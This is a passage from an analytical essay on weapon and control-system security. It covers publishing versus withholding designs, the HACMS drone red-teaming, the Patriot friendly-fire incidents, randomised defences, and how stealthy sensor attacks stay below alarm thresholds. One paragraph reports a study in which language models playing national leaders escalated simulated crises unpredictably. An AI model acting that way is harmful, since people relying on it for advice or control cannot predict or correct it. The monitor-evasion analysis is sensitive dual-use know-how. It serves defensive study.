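Even if the owner must plan for a leak, he can still ask whether to publish the design himself. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, asked this about software in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002). Open-source programmers held that publishing code lets many people find and fix its flaws, and their opponents replied that it also helps attackers find them. Anderson argued that under standard assumptions the two effects cancel.

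A large program contains many bugs, some that turn up within minutes and others that appear once in a million hours. Testers find the easy ones first, so progress slows. According to the usual models of software reliability, if testers remove each bug as they find it, the chance that the next test finds another after $t$ tests is about

$$E \approx \frac{K}{t}$$

where $K$ depends on the quality of the original code. An attacker's attempt is one more test, so $E$ is also his chance of success per attempt.

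Suppose the source code is secret, which makes each test $\lambda$ times less effective. The $t$ tests are then equivalent to only $t/\lambda$ tests with the code, so an attacker who had the code would succeed with probability $\lambda K/t$. But if the attacker doesn't have the code either, his attempts are also $\lambda$ times less effective, which brings his chance back to $K/t$.

The table applies the formula to an invented system with $K = 1$, 10,000 tests and $\lambda = 10$.

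| Testers see the design | Attacker sees the design | Attacker's chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 in 10,000 |
| no | no | 1 in 10,000 |
| yes | no | 1 in 100,000 |
| no | yes | 1 in 1,000 |

A weapon's owner wants the third row, where the owner's engineers have the drawings and the enemy does not. Anderson thought a software company could not keep this advantage for long, because after release tens of thousands of outside testers, working without the source code, soon do far more testing than its staff did. A weapon has no such outside testers, so its owner's advantage can last.

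But secrecy also means fewer friendly testers. Suppose a secret weapon gets only a third of the tests that an open one would. The attacker's chance rises to 3 in 100,000, which is still better for the owner than the 1 in 10,000 of an open design. If the design then leaks, the chance rises to 3 in 10,000, which is worse than if the owner had published it from the start. With these figures, secrecy is better for the owner only if the probability of a leak is below about 26%.

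Anderson's argument applies only to systems with many bugs, each of which disappears once somebody finds it. The interceptor's weakness against late turns is a single physical limit that its makers could calculate from their own figures, so more readers would only rediscover it. Openness is more useful when the fault is in the weapon's software or in an unwritten assumption, such as the gun's assumption about air temperature.

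Anderson also described conditions that break the tie, such as suppliers being slow to act on what they learn. A 1980s study found that IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson's team once gave a supplier nine months' warning of a flaw, and the supplier spent that time arguing about which department was to blame. He thought little might get done without the threat of publicity, and a secret weapon's makers face less of that threat.

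Rare bugs favour the attacker whether the design is open or closed. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. Defenders who spend a million hours will have removed only about 1,000 bugs, so the attacker's bug is almost certainly still there. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of the argument, Anderson rejected the reading that open systems are never better. He meant his equivalence theorem to direct attention to such asymmetries.

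### A drone whose attackers had the source code

A proof removes rare bugs along with common ones, so a verified system should be safer to publish than most. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ended in 2017. The programme's researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots.

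*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes an adversary model that gave attackers complete knowledge of the design and all the source code but no physical access to the vehicle, and assumed that the hardware worked correctly. A red team of professional hackers first spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune, according to DARPA, but the red team soon reached its flight-control computer.

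The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software and proved several properties of it, including that the quadcopter drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that arrives. After 16 months they handed the rebuilt quadcopter to the red team, who again had six weeks and all the code and documents but could not break in.

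In the second phase, the researchers gave the hackers administrator's control of one compartment of the onboard computer, which ran unverified software for the camera. The verified seL4 kernel separated it from the compartment that handled messages from the ground. The hackers had another six weeks but never got out of the camera's compartment. During one flight they launched a full attack from inside it, which destroyed the camera software but did not affect the flight. Fisher adds in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the hackers had even taken part in design meetings. In August 2021 DARPA invited anyone at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, to attack the quadcopter, and nobody succeeded, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

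The red team had the source code both before and after the rebuilding, so the improvement came from the rebuilding and the proofs, not from a change in openness. This shows that the rebuilt vehicles did not depend on secrecy to resist this kind of attack. However, the red team had to stay within the adversary model, which did not allow them to tamper with the hardware. Fisher and colleagues also note that jamming can still stop messages from reaching the quadcopter. An enemy in a war could try both tampering and jamming. The main source for the programme's success is also the people who ran it.

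Only the quadcopter was open to all the researchers. They developed their tools on it, and Boeing's engineers then applied the tools to the helicopter. Apart from the red team, only people with ties to Boeing had access to the helicopter. A weapon's maker could likewise develop its methods on an open system and get wide scrutiny of them without publishing the weapon.

### A published list of assumptions

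The developers of the seL4 kernel also publish what their proofs take for granted. *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of low-level code, on one type of processor, that the developers assume to be correct, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code that the proof leaves out. They also assume that the hardware behaves as the model predicts and that any devices that can write directly to memory are well behaved. They state that their proof of secrecy does not cover timing, the gap that Spectre exploited.

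They give a practical reason for publishing. With a complete list of assumptions, people can decide whether to trust the system by checking a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. They advise anyone worried about the proof to look at the assumptions first, because these are much more likely to cause problems.

Outsiders have found faults by testing what a proof assumed. In 2011 the researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs in compilers, the programs that translate source code for a processor, after testing the compilers on randomly generated programs. A few of the bugs were in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. They were in a part that the proof didn't cover and in CompCert's model of the hardware. Its developers have since repaired and verified the uncovered part. Regehr's team spent about six years of processor time looking for programs that CompCert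 translated wrongly, and found no such errors in the verified core.

The seL4 list of assumptions is useful because its readers can act on it. Anyone who connects a device that writes directly to memory learns from the list that they must verify the device's driver. For 14 years nobody did the equivalent check for Wi-Fi, which made KRACK possible. An attacker can also use the list to target the drivers, but a careful builder will have checked them by then. A customer who reads that the interceptor's verification assumes a turn at least 2 seconds before impact can't act on it in the same way, because they can't make the enemy turn early.

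### Patriot and friendly aircraft in 2003

The people who most need to know a weapon's limits are often those who work beside it. Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radar transmissions) coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

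Programmers had based the classification criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles in service around the world, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado met these criteria during an ordinary descent towards its airfield. The British board of inquiry thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. A broad adversary model covers more kinds of attack, but this one also matched a friendly aircraft. There was no single cause, as Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament. The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's coded radio query, had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The board thought the most likely cause of the fault was a power failure, which the cockpit instruments don't always show.

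Better knowledge of how Patriot classifies what it detects could have helped both the planners and the battery's crew. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for its return, but the staff who wrote them had not accounted for where the Patriot batteries could fire. A planner who knew which descents looked like a missile's could have chosen a different one. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice in recognising false alarms. The board found that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

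The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted three such incidents in the war. Patriot batteries fired on two coalition aircraft, killing three crew members, and a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its crew took for an enemy missile system. The board's figures show why trust in the software was misplaced. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms beside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. The same software would deserve much more trust in a mass missile attack with few friendly aircraft about. Operators can adjust their trust to the situation only if they know how the software errs. According to an Army briefing reported in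 Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of their skill in keeping track of all aircraft.

None of these findings lists secrecy as a cause. One problem was that the battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The forces concerned also already knew about some of the problems. The Defense Science Board noted that the identification system had performed poorly in many exercises, and it was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. This resembles the behavior of Anderson's suppliers. Still, the cases show what happens when crews and planners lack the knowledge, and secrecy is a common reason they lack it.

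Each additional person who knows a fact makes a leak more likely. If each person has one chance in 10,000 of leaking it in a year, the chance of a leak that year is about 5% when 500 people know it and about 39% when 5,000 do. Pilots and planners need to know which flight paths provoke fire, but they don't need to know the latest turn that an interceptor can follow, so the owner can tell many people the first fact and few the second.

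### An opponent who doesn't know the trigger

In a crisis short of war, the opponent's ignorance is also dangerous. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) argues that effective control of an autonomous system requires an operator who can predict what it will do, including the conditions under which it will fail, and who can correct it. A faulty autonomous weapon might fire at the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and others of the same type might fail with it, which could escalate a crisis by accident. Scharre is writing about the weapon's owner, but a foreign pilot who strays near the weapon knows less than its operators do and can't switch it off.

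Suppose the invented gun guards a base near a border and fires without further orders at any aircraft within 10 kilometres that doesn't identify itself. The neighbouring state flies 2,000 patrols a year along the border. Its pilots don't know about the 10-kilometre limit, and on one flight in 1,000 they cross it by mistake. The gun shoots down two aircraft a year that weren't attacking, and each time the two governments have to work out whether it was an attack. If the owner published the limit, most of those pilots would stay outside it, but the neighbour could then fly spy drones at 10.1 kilometres all day.

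The political scientist Dan Altman has studied how states exploit gaps in red lines, the limits an opponent has threatened to defend by force. A state looks for a way to take what it wants without committing the act its opponent has threatened to respond to. Both sides did this in the Berlin crisis of 1948–49. The Soviet Union closed the roads and railways to the city's western sectors without attacking the Western troops there, and the Western powers flew in supplies, which Soviet forces could not have stopped without shooting at the aircraft.

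These are attacks just outside an envelope, though few people die in them. A government can decide that a new provocation has crossed its line, but a gun with a fixed rule to fire within 10 kilometres will never fire at a drone at 10.1. The gun's owner has more freedom than the interceptor's makers, because he chooses where the line goes. If drones can photograph the base from 10 kilometres but not from 15, he can set the rule at 15 and publish it, provided the extra 5 kilometres don't cross the border. He could also keep the line vague so that the opponent stays well back, but that won't deter a pilot who is lost.

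Governments can agree on such rules instead of announcing them alone. Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz have since proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. The 1972 agreement barred each navy's ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other's ships. It dealt with behaviour that might provoke fire and did not require either navy to reveal how well its weapons worked.

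### What to publish and what to withhold

The naval agreement suggests that a weapon's owner can publish what provokes it to fire but should withhold what defeats it. The table applies this distinction to the invented weapons.

| Fact | Who could be told | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Area in which the gun fires at unidentified aircraft | everyone | Pilots can stay out of it |
| How to signal a navigation error and turn back | everyone | It prevents accidental shootings |
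| Latest turn the interceptor can follow | a few engineers and commanders | Only an attacker would use it to plan a flight |
| Number of interceptors and time to reload | commanders | It tells an enemy how many missiles to send |
| Flight paths that the software classifies as a missile | own and allied planners | Friendly pilots must avoid them, and enemy designers want to avoid them too |

The division fails in the last row. A Tornado planner would have used the classification criteria to keep a friendly aircraft from looking like a missile, and an enemy could use them to make a missile look like a friendly aircraft. Any exact description of when a weapon fires also describes when it doesn't. The owner can test a proposed disclosure by asking whether someone who obeys it could still do serious harm. Telling aircraft to stay 15 kilometres from the base passes the test if they carry no weapon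 with that range. Promising never to fire at anything slower than 50 metres per second fails it, because the enemy can build slow drones.

If a weapon's software learned its trigger from data, the owner may not know exactly what the trigger is. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a study in which five language models, including GPT-4, played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Those models are old now, and advising a government is very different from aiming a gun, but a developer who can't predict when his software will fire can't publish a rule for when it will.

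Opponents also have to believe what the owner publishes. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with the same first stage by measuring neutron radiation. A model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its code give no outward sign of what it will do. Help Net Security suggests that governments start by agreeing on what to share for inspection, such as weights, code, training data and logs, with safeguards so that no country has to hand over everything. But an opponent with a weapon's weights could also search them offline for inputs that fool it, so a more convincing inspection gives opponents more of what they need to attack the weapon. Opponents can check a simple distance rule by watching the gun for a few months, though a software update could change the rule without their noticing.

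Some facts that friendly forces need and enemies must not have can be changed regularly, like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. An enemy who knew a permanent corridor could send missiles down it, but if the corridor moves every day, knowing yesterday's doesn't help. Each new corridor then has to reach every pilot and battery in time. The battery that shot down the Tornado had not loaded one of the identification codes that all coalition aircraft were using, and the British board thought its poor communications might have been the reason.

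## Defences that work when the enemy knows the envelope

An owner who follows Kerckhoffs's advice plans for an enemy who has read the whole assumption set, $A$. He can still make actions outside $A$ less harmful, make their results unpredictable, change $A$ before the enemy's response is ready, or notice sooner when the enemy acts outside $A$.

### Failing by degrees

An ordinary contract requires nothing of a weapon outside $A$. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) explain why this matters in synthesis, where a program writes control software directly from a specification. They give the example of a flight control system that must work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When more planes arrive, the system meets its contract whatever it does, so it might stop serving any planes. Its owners would much rather it ignored the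 extra planes or responded a little more slowly.

The guarantee for the battery of 20 interceptors assumes that no more than 20 missiles arrive within an hour. If 21 arrive, software that stops 20 of them and software that stops none both satisfy the contract. If the software stops none, one extra missile gets the enemy 21 hits. The makers can prevent this by also proving that when $n > 20$ missiles arrive, at most $n-20$ get through. The enemy then has to send at least 30 missiles to get 10 hits.

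Bloem and colleagues describe the general method, robust synthesis. Designers choose one measure of how badly the environment breaks its assumptions and another of how badly the system breaks its guarantees, then bound the worst-case ratio of the second to the first. For the battery, the ratio is one hit for each missile over the limit. Another method, k-resilience, keeps the full guarantee through up to $k$ violations, provided a quiet period follows in which the system can recover. This suits faults such as stray bit errors, but an enemy who knows $k$ will send $k+1$ violations, and he decides whether there is a quiet period.

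They also point out that a system can satisfy its contract by making the contract's assumptions about the environment false. A coach who promises to win unless one of his players gets hurt could keep his promise by injuring one. If the gun's contract assumes low radar noise, software generated from that contract alone could satisfy it by switching on the base's own jammer.

Rungger and Tabuada (2013), in *A Notion of Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a definition that covers physical quantities as well as counts. Let $I_t$ measure how large the disturbance is at step $t$, and $O_t$ how far the system's behaviour is from what its designers want. The system is robust if

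$$O_t \le \max_{t' \le t}\; \mu\big(\gamma(I_{t'}),\, t-t'\big)$$

The function $\gamma$ converts the size of a disturbance into the size of its effect. It is continuous and increasing, and it is zero when there is no disturbance. The function $\mu$ shrinks that effect towards zero over time. A disturbance that never exceeds $c$ therefore has an effect of at most $\gamma(c)$.

For the interceptor, let the disturbance $e$ be the amount by which a missile's acceleration exceeds the assumed 50 m/s², with the turn still 2 seconds before impact. The missile then escapes by $2e - 2.4$ metres, or not at all if that is negative. The miss distance therefore stays within the bound $\gamma(e) = 2e$ and grows gradually with the excess. An excess of 10%, or 5 m/s², gives a miss of 7.6 metres, under the bound of 10.

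But this interceptor has to hit its target directly, so a miss of 10 centimetres does the defender as much harm as one of 7.6 metres. If we score a hit as 0 and an escape as 1, the score jumps from 0 to 1 when the excess passes 1.2 m/s². A continuous $\gamma$ still exists, such as $e/1.2$, but only because the limit the makers proved is slightly below the real one. If the two limits were equal, any excess, however small, would raise the score to 1, and no $\gamma$ could satisfy the definition.

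Engineers can make the loss gradual by adding a warhead. We ignore the warhead's weight and assume that its chance of destroying the missile falls by 10 percentage points for every metre of the miss.

| Missile's acceleration | Miss | Stopped without warhead | Stopped with warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 m/s² | none | 100% | 100% |
| 52 m/s² | 1.6 m | 0% | 84% |
| 53 m/s² | 3.6 m | 0% | 64% |
| 55 m/s² | 7.6 m | 0% | 24% |

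An enemy who wants three quarters of his missiles to get through now needs an airframe that can reach about 55 m/s², where 52 would have been enough. The warhead does almost nothing against a turn 1 second before impact, because that turn carries the missile 10.6 metres clear. The turn also demands nothing extra of the enemy. Gradual failure makes an attack harder only where each further step demands more of him.

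The definition of robustness matters. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (2012) calls a system robust if finitely many failures by the environment cause only finitely many failures by the system. Under this definition, a battery that missed the next thousand missiles after a single failure by the environment would count as robust. Bloem and colleagues also object that existing methods assume a perfectly hostile environment, so the resulting systems may do less than they could in a kinder one. This is a smaller fault in a weapon because its enemy is hostile, although other parts of its environment, such as the weather, are not.

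### Drawing lots

Suppose engineers write two guidance programs for the interceptor, one for missiles that turn early and one for missiles that turn late. The table gives the share of missiles each program would stop.

| | Missile turns early | Missile turns late |
|---|---|---|
| Program for early turns | 90% | 10% |
| Program for late turns | 40% | 80% |

If the battery always uses the program for early turns, an enemy who knows this will turn late and lose only 10% of his missiles. If it always uses the program for late turns, he will turn early and lose 40%. Suppose instead that the launcher chooses at random for each interceptor, using the program for early turns one time in three. Against early turns it stops $\frac{1}{3}\times 90 + \frac{2}{3}\times 40$, about 57%. Against late turns it stops $\frac{1}{3}\times 10 + \frac{2}{3}\times 80$, also about 57%. Even an enemy who knows both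 programs and the odds loses about 57% of his missiles, whether he turns early or late.

The draw works like a cipher key. The owner can change it with every shot, and it has to stay secret only until the interceptor starts to manoeuvre. If the battery drew only once a night, the attacker would learn the result from the first few missiles and could use it for the rest of the salvo.

If the enemy learns each draw in time to choose his turn, the interceptors stop only 30% of his missiles, compared with 40% if the battery always used the program for late turns. With these figures, drawing lots is better as long as the enemy learns fewer than about 62% of the draws. Drawing lots also doesn't help against an attack that beats both programs.

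*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) studied what a defender should do when part of the random guard assignment leaks. Researchers have used games of this kind to plan security at Los Angeles airport. In a simple example, a defender can guard two of four targets. If the attacker strikes target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 if it is guarded and loses 2 if it is not. If the attacker strikes target 3 or 4, the defender gains 2 if it is guarded and loses 1 if it is not. The attacker gains what the defender loses and loses what the defender gains, and he knows how likely each target is to be guarded. The defender's best strategy is to guard targets 1 and 2 two thirds of the time each and targets 3 and 4 one third of the time each, which lets him break even on average.

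Now let the attacker see, just before he strikes, whether target 1 has a guard.

| How the defender draws the two targets | Defender's average result |
|---|---|
| Targets 1 and 2 together two thirds of the time, otherwise 3 and 4 | −1.33 |
| The same odds for each target, spread over all six possible pairs | −0.89 |
| Target 1 always, with target 2 (odds 5/9), 3 (2/9) or 4 (2/9) | −0.33 |

In the first row, an attacker who sees a guard at target 1 knows that 3 and 4 are open. The second row keeps each target's odds of being guarded the same, but the attacker learns much less about the other targets from seeing a guard at target 1. In the last row, which is the best possible defence, the defender guards target 1 every time, so the attacker learns nothing by watching it. The defender still does worse than he would without the leak.

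For a weapon's owner this suggests fixing the choices that an enemy can observe in time to exploit and randomising the others. An enemy can detect a radar's frequency before he commits his missiles, but he can't see which guidance program an interceptor carries. Xu and colleagues proved that a key step in calculating the best way to randomise is NP-hard even for this simple type of game, although they found a fast method for cases where only a few targets can leak. Their model covers only leaks from one target at a time, and a spy may learn more.

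Randomising requires more verification, because the makers have to verify every program that the launcher might choose. If one program needed 200 test firings, two need 400. The weapon is certain to stop only the attacks that lie inside the assumption sets of both programs, $A_1 \cap A_2$, usually a smaller region than either set. If only one program covers an attack, the guaranteed chance of stopping it is the probability that the launcher picks that program. The owner gives up certainty over a region that the enemy knows how to leave, and gets a probabilistic guarantee over a wider region.

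Randomising how a weapon intercepts its targets also makes misses harder for crews to interpret. A miss might be a fault or an unlucky draw, so crews need to see more misses before they can tell that the enemy has found something new. The makers should not randomise which targets the weapon chooses, because friendly pilots need to know what makes it fire.

### Changing the weapon

If a weapon changes before the enemy fields his response to it, he has wasted the money he spent on that response. Ukraine is trying to speed up such changes to the Patriot system. Yehor Cherniev, deputy chairman of the Ukrainian parliament's committee on national security, defence and intelligence, told Business Insider that Ukraine passes information on Russian strikes to Lockheed Martin, which makes Patriot's PAC-3 interceptors, so that the company can adjust them. He called it a technology race, according to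 Pravda's *Moskva pritvrdzuje, Kyjev inovuje*, a Slovak account of the interview. Dnes.bg's *Украйна и „Пейтриът“ в координация, Русия маневрира с нова ракетна стратегия*, a Bulgarian account, reports that a Lockheed spokesman wouldn't discuss foreign military activities but said the company was accelerating upgrades to counter evolving threats.

Cherniev also said Russia combines several tactics, including cruise missiles and drones without warheads that use up interceptors. Engineers who receive the data therefore have to work out which tactic let a particular missile through.

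A software correction can reach interceptors already in storage, but a hardware change has to wait for new production. A PAC-3 takes more than two years to build and relies on over 400 companies, according to the Atlantic Council's *Putin escalates ballistic missile attacks as Patriot shortages leave Ukraine defenseless*, and allies who order new systems wait up to seven years. *Why Ukraine's new Patriot deal won't solve its biggest air defense problem* (Mukhina, 2026) reported in November that the United States has approved the sale of 500 PAC-3s to Ukraine for $2.1 billion, but that deliveries will come only after 2030. In October, *PAC-3 Edge Will Be The Most Capable Patriot Interceptor Ever* (Newdick, 2026) described a successor that is meant to have more range, altitude and manoeuvrability but has yet to be proven in testing. If a repair takes 24 months and the enemy needs six to learn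 and respond, as in the earlier model, the weapon is protected only 20% of the time.

Electronic warfare units can change faster, because much of what they change is data. Aircraft use digital libraries called mission data files to identify and counter threats such as hostile radars. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing produces these files for the US Air Force. Its commander, Colonel Josh Koslov, once called a three-hour update a "moonshot" and now considers it within reach, according to Losey (2024), in *US Air Force says it’s on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates*. Three hours is a goal rather than a measured time, and published figures for actual updates are scarce. New data also can't overcome hardware limits, so a new file would not have made the jammers Israel had in 1973 transmit in a band that their hardware didn't cover.

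### Why checking may take longest

Somebody also has to check each new mission data file. DVIDS's *ACC command team gets inside look at Air Force’s EMSO wing* (2026), an article from the US military's media service, reports that senior officers visiting the wing in March 2026 watched the "meticulous process" of validating and verifying these files.

Suppose engineers need three hours to change the invented gun's software. To claim again, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than 1.5% of the time, they have to fire at 200 target drones without a miss, which takes 20 days at 10 firings a day. If they settle for a failure rate below 5%, they need 59 firings without a miss, which takes six days. Better programmers would barely shorten either schedule. To finish sooner, the owner has to buy more drones and range time or accept less certainty.

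A formal proof may be quicker to repeat. A computer can often recheck it without help if only a number has changed. But if the program's structure has changed, people may have to rewrite part of the proof, and a proof can be many times longer than its program, as seL4's is.

Contracts between components can limit how much the makers must verify again after a change. If new radar software still keeps the position error below 1 metre under the same noise limit, the proof about the shell still holds, and they need to verify only the radar. If the error grows to 1.5 metres, the shell has 3.5 metres left to cover the drone's swerve, and the guaranteed limit on the drone's acceleration falls from 32 to 28 m/s². A drone that the old version would have stopped could then get through.

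An owner under attack will be tempted to skip the checks. A rushed update meant to catch late turns might weaken the weapon against early ones, or it might widen the range of flight paths that the software classifies as a missile's, the kind of broad criteria that led Patriot to mistake the Tornado for a missile. The makers can largely avoid the choice between speed and checking by verifying several modes in peacetime and keeping them in reserve. The owner can then switch modes in hours instead of weeks, though this helps only until the reserve runs out or a spy copies it.

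Some researchers want software to revise its own specification while it runs. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) deals with systems that weaken their assumptions step by step when the environment breaks them, and weaken their guarantees too where necessary. It cautions that such a system can fit its assumptions too closely to what it has seen, and that adapting during operation can create new vulnerabilities. An enemy could exploit this by attacking with unusual flight paths for a week, so that the weapon weakens its guarantee against ordinary ones, and then returning to ordinary attacks.

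### Alarms and the attacks that stay below them

Owners can start a repair only after they notice that something is wrong, and a monitor can tell them sooner. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, add an alarm to the contract:

$$(A \Rightarrow G) \;\land\; (\neg A \Rightarrow \text{Alarm})$$

While the assumptions hold, the component meets its guarantee, and when they fail, the monitor should raise an alarm. The enemy now has to find an action that lies outside $A$, does enough harm and doesn't set off the monitor.

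The monitor can be wrong too. Sokolsky and colleagues tried their method on a program that adds up the distance travelled from a list of GPS readings, each on its own line with a time, a latitude and a longitude. They considered two versions of the program. If a new sensor adds altitude to each reading, the first version mistakes the altitude for the next reading's time, the values soon stop making sense, and the monitor raises repeated alarms. If the line breaks disappear, the second version reads only the first point and reports a wrong distance. The monitor raises no alarm because it checks the values that the program reads, which all look normal.

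They therefore also verify the monitor, to make sure it never raises an alarm while the assumptions hold. They leave open exactly which violations it misses. The gun's makers would have the same problem with cold air, because a monitor that only tracks drones can't detect that the shell is flying slowly.

An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. When a missile turns 1 second before impact, the interceptor's crew can do nothing about that missile. But they can learn from the alarm before the next one arrives, which saves some of the time a defender otherwise spends wondering whether a few misses are bad luck.

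Sensors are noisy, so a monitor has to tolerate small deviations and raise the alarm only above some threshold. An enemy who knows the threshold can stay below it. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues studied such an attacker in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016). The attacker controls a sensor or a pump in a plant and knows the owner's model of the plant, the test that triggers the alarm, and its threshold. If the owner lowers the threshold, the attacker adjusts the attack to stay under the new one. Because the detection rate is then zero by definition, they proposed judging a monitor by how much damage an undetected attack can do per minute, weighed against how often the monitor raises a false alarm.

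They compared two kinds of test. Both start from the residual $r_k$, the difference between what a sensor reports at step $k$ and what the model predicted. A stateless test raises the alarm when a single residual exceeds the threshold $\tau$. A stateful test keeps a running total,

$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - \delta)$$

and raises the alarm when the total exceeds $\tau$. The allowance $\delta$ is slightly more than the average residual in normal operation, so that ordinary noise doesn't build up. Against the stateless test, the attacker can add an error of $\tau$ at every step. Against the stateful one, he can use up $\tau$ once and then add only $\delta$ per step.

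Suppose the invented gun's radar reports a drone's position ten times a second and an enemy can falsify the reports. The threshold $\tau$ is 0.5 metres in both tests, and $\delta$ is 0.05 metres.

| Time since the attack began | Hidden error, stateless test | Hidden error, stateful test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 1 m | 0.6 m |
| 1 s | 5 m | 1 m |
| 5 s | 25 m | 3 m |

The proof about the shell covers radar errors of up to 1 metre. The enemy brings the error to that limit in 0.2 seconds against one test and in 1 second against the other.

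Urbina and colleagues ran real attacks of this sort on a room-sized water treatment plant. In one, the attacker falsified the level reported for a tank, which would spill if the true level rose 0.3 metres above the reported one. With the stateless test, they could prevent a spill only by setting a threshold so low that it caused many false alarms. The stateful test prevented a spill with a false alarm about every 170 minutes. In another, the attacker tried to make the water acidic enough to damage the plant. He needed less than three minutes against the weakest of three models and more than five against the best, but none could stop him if he had enough time.

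Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, put a limit on the damage that doesn't depend on how the attacker goes about it. Their attacker controls every sensor and wants to stay hidden. The error he can cause is at most

$$\alpha d + \beta \nu$$

where $d$ is the largest natural disturbance, $\nu$ is the alarm threshold, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the system and on the software that estimates its state. Lowering the threshold reduces the bound in proportion. Suppose that noise alone can cause an error of up to 1 metre, $\alpha d$ is 0.6 metres and $\beta$ is 2. To keep a hidden attacker within the same 1 metre, the owner has to set the threshold at 0.2. If ordinary noise sometimes produces residuals of 0.3, he will get false alarms. Stafström and colleagues found that this is the usual situation. With a threshold high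 enough to avoid every false alarm, the bound under attack is almost always larger than the bound without one.

Their guarantee also needs a system that settles back by itself after a disturbance. Otherwise a hidden attacker can increase the error without limit. A radar's estimate of a drone's position doesn't settle back by itself, which is why the errors in the table keep growing. A weapon's engagement lasts only seconds, though, so the error has less time to grow than in a water plant, which runs for years.

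The owner can also choose the threshold at random. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) covers ways of choosing thresholds to limit what a hidden attacker can do. Suppose the radar's stateless test uses a threshold of either 0.2 or 0.5 metres, chosen with equal odds for each report. An attacker who adds 0.5 metres to every report has one chance in 1,024 of staying hidden for ten reports. Even though he knows the odds, he has to keep to 0.2 metres to be sure of staying hidden. The low threshold still causes false alarms whenever it is used.

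Some monitors test the sensors actively. In physical watermarking, the controller adds a small secret movement to its commands and checks that the sensors report it. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) notes that the resulting loss of control performance may be unacceptable in safety-critical systems. If the interceptor gave up 2 of its 80 m/s² of acceleration to a watermark, it could move only 99.8 metres in response to a turn 2 seconds before impact. The missile moves 100 metres, so the guarantee would fail at the edge of the old envelope.

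The makers also have to decide what the weapon does when the alarm sounds. If it holds its fire, the enemy can trigger the alarm and attack while the weapon isn't firing. If it asks an operator, the enemy can cause false alarms every night until the operator stops paying attention. It could instead fire two interceptors at any missile that looks suspicious. If each has a 30% chance of hitting such a missile, two have a 51% chance. But ten suspicious missiles would then use up the battery's 20 interceptors, so the makers would also have to limit how many extra interceptors it may fire in an hour.
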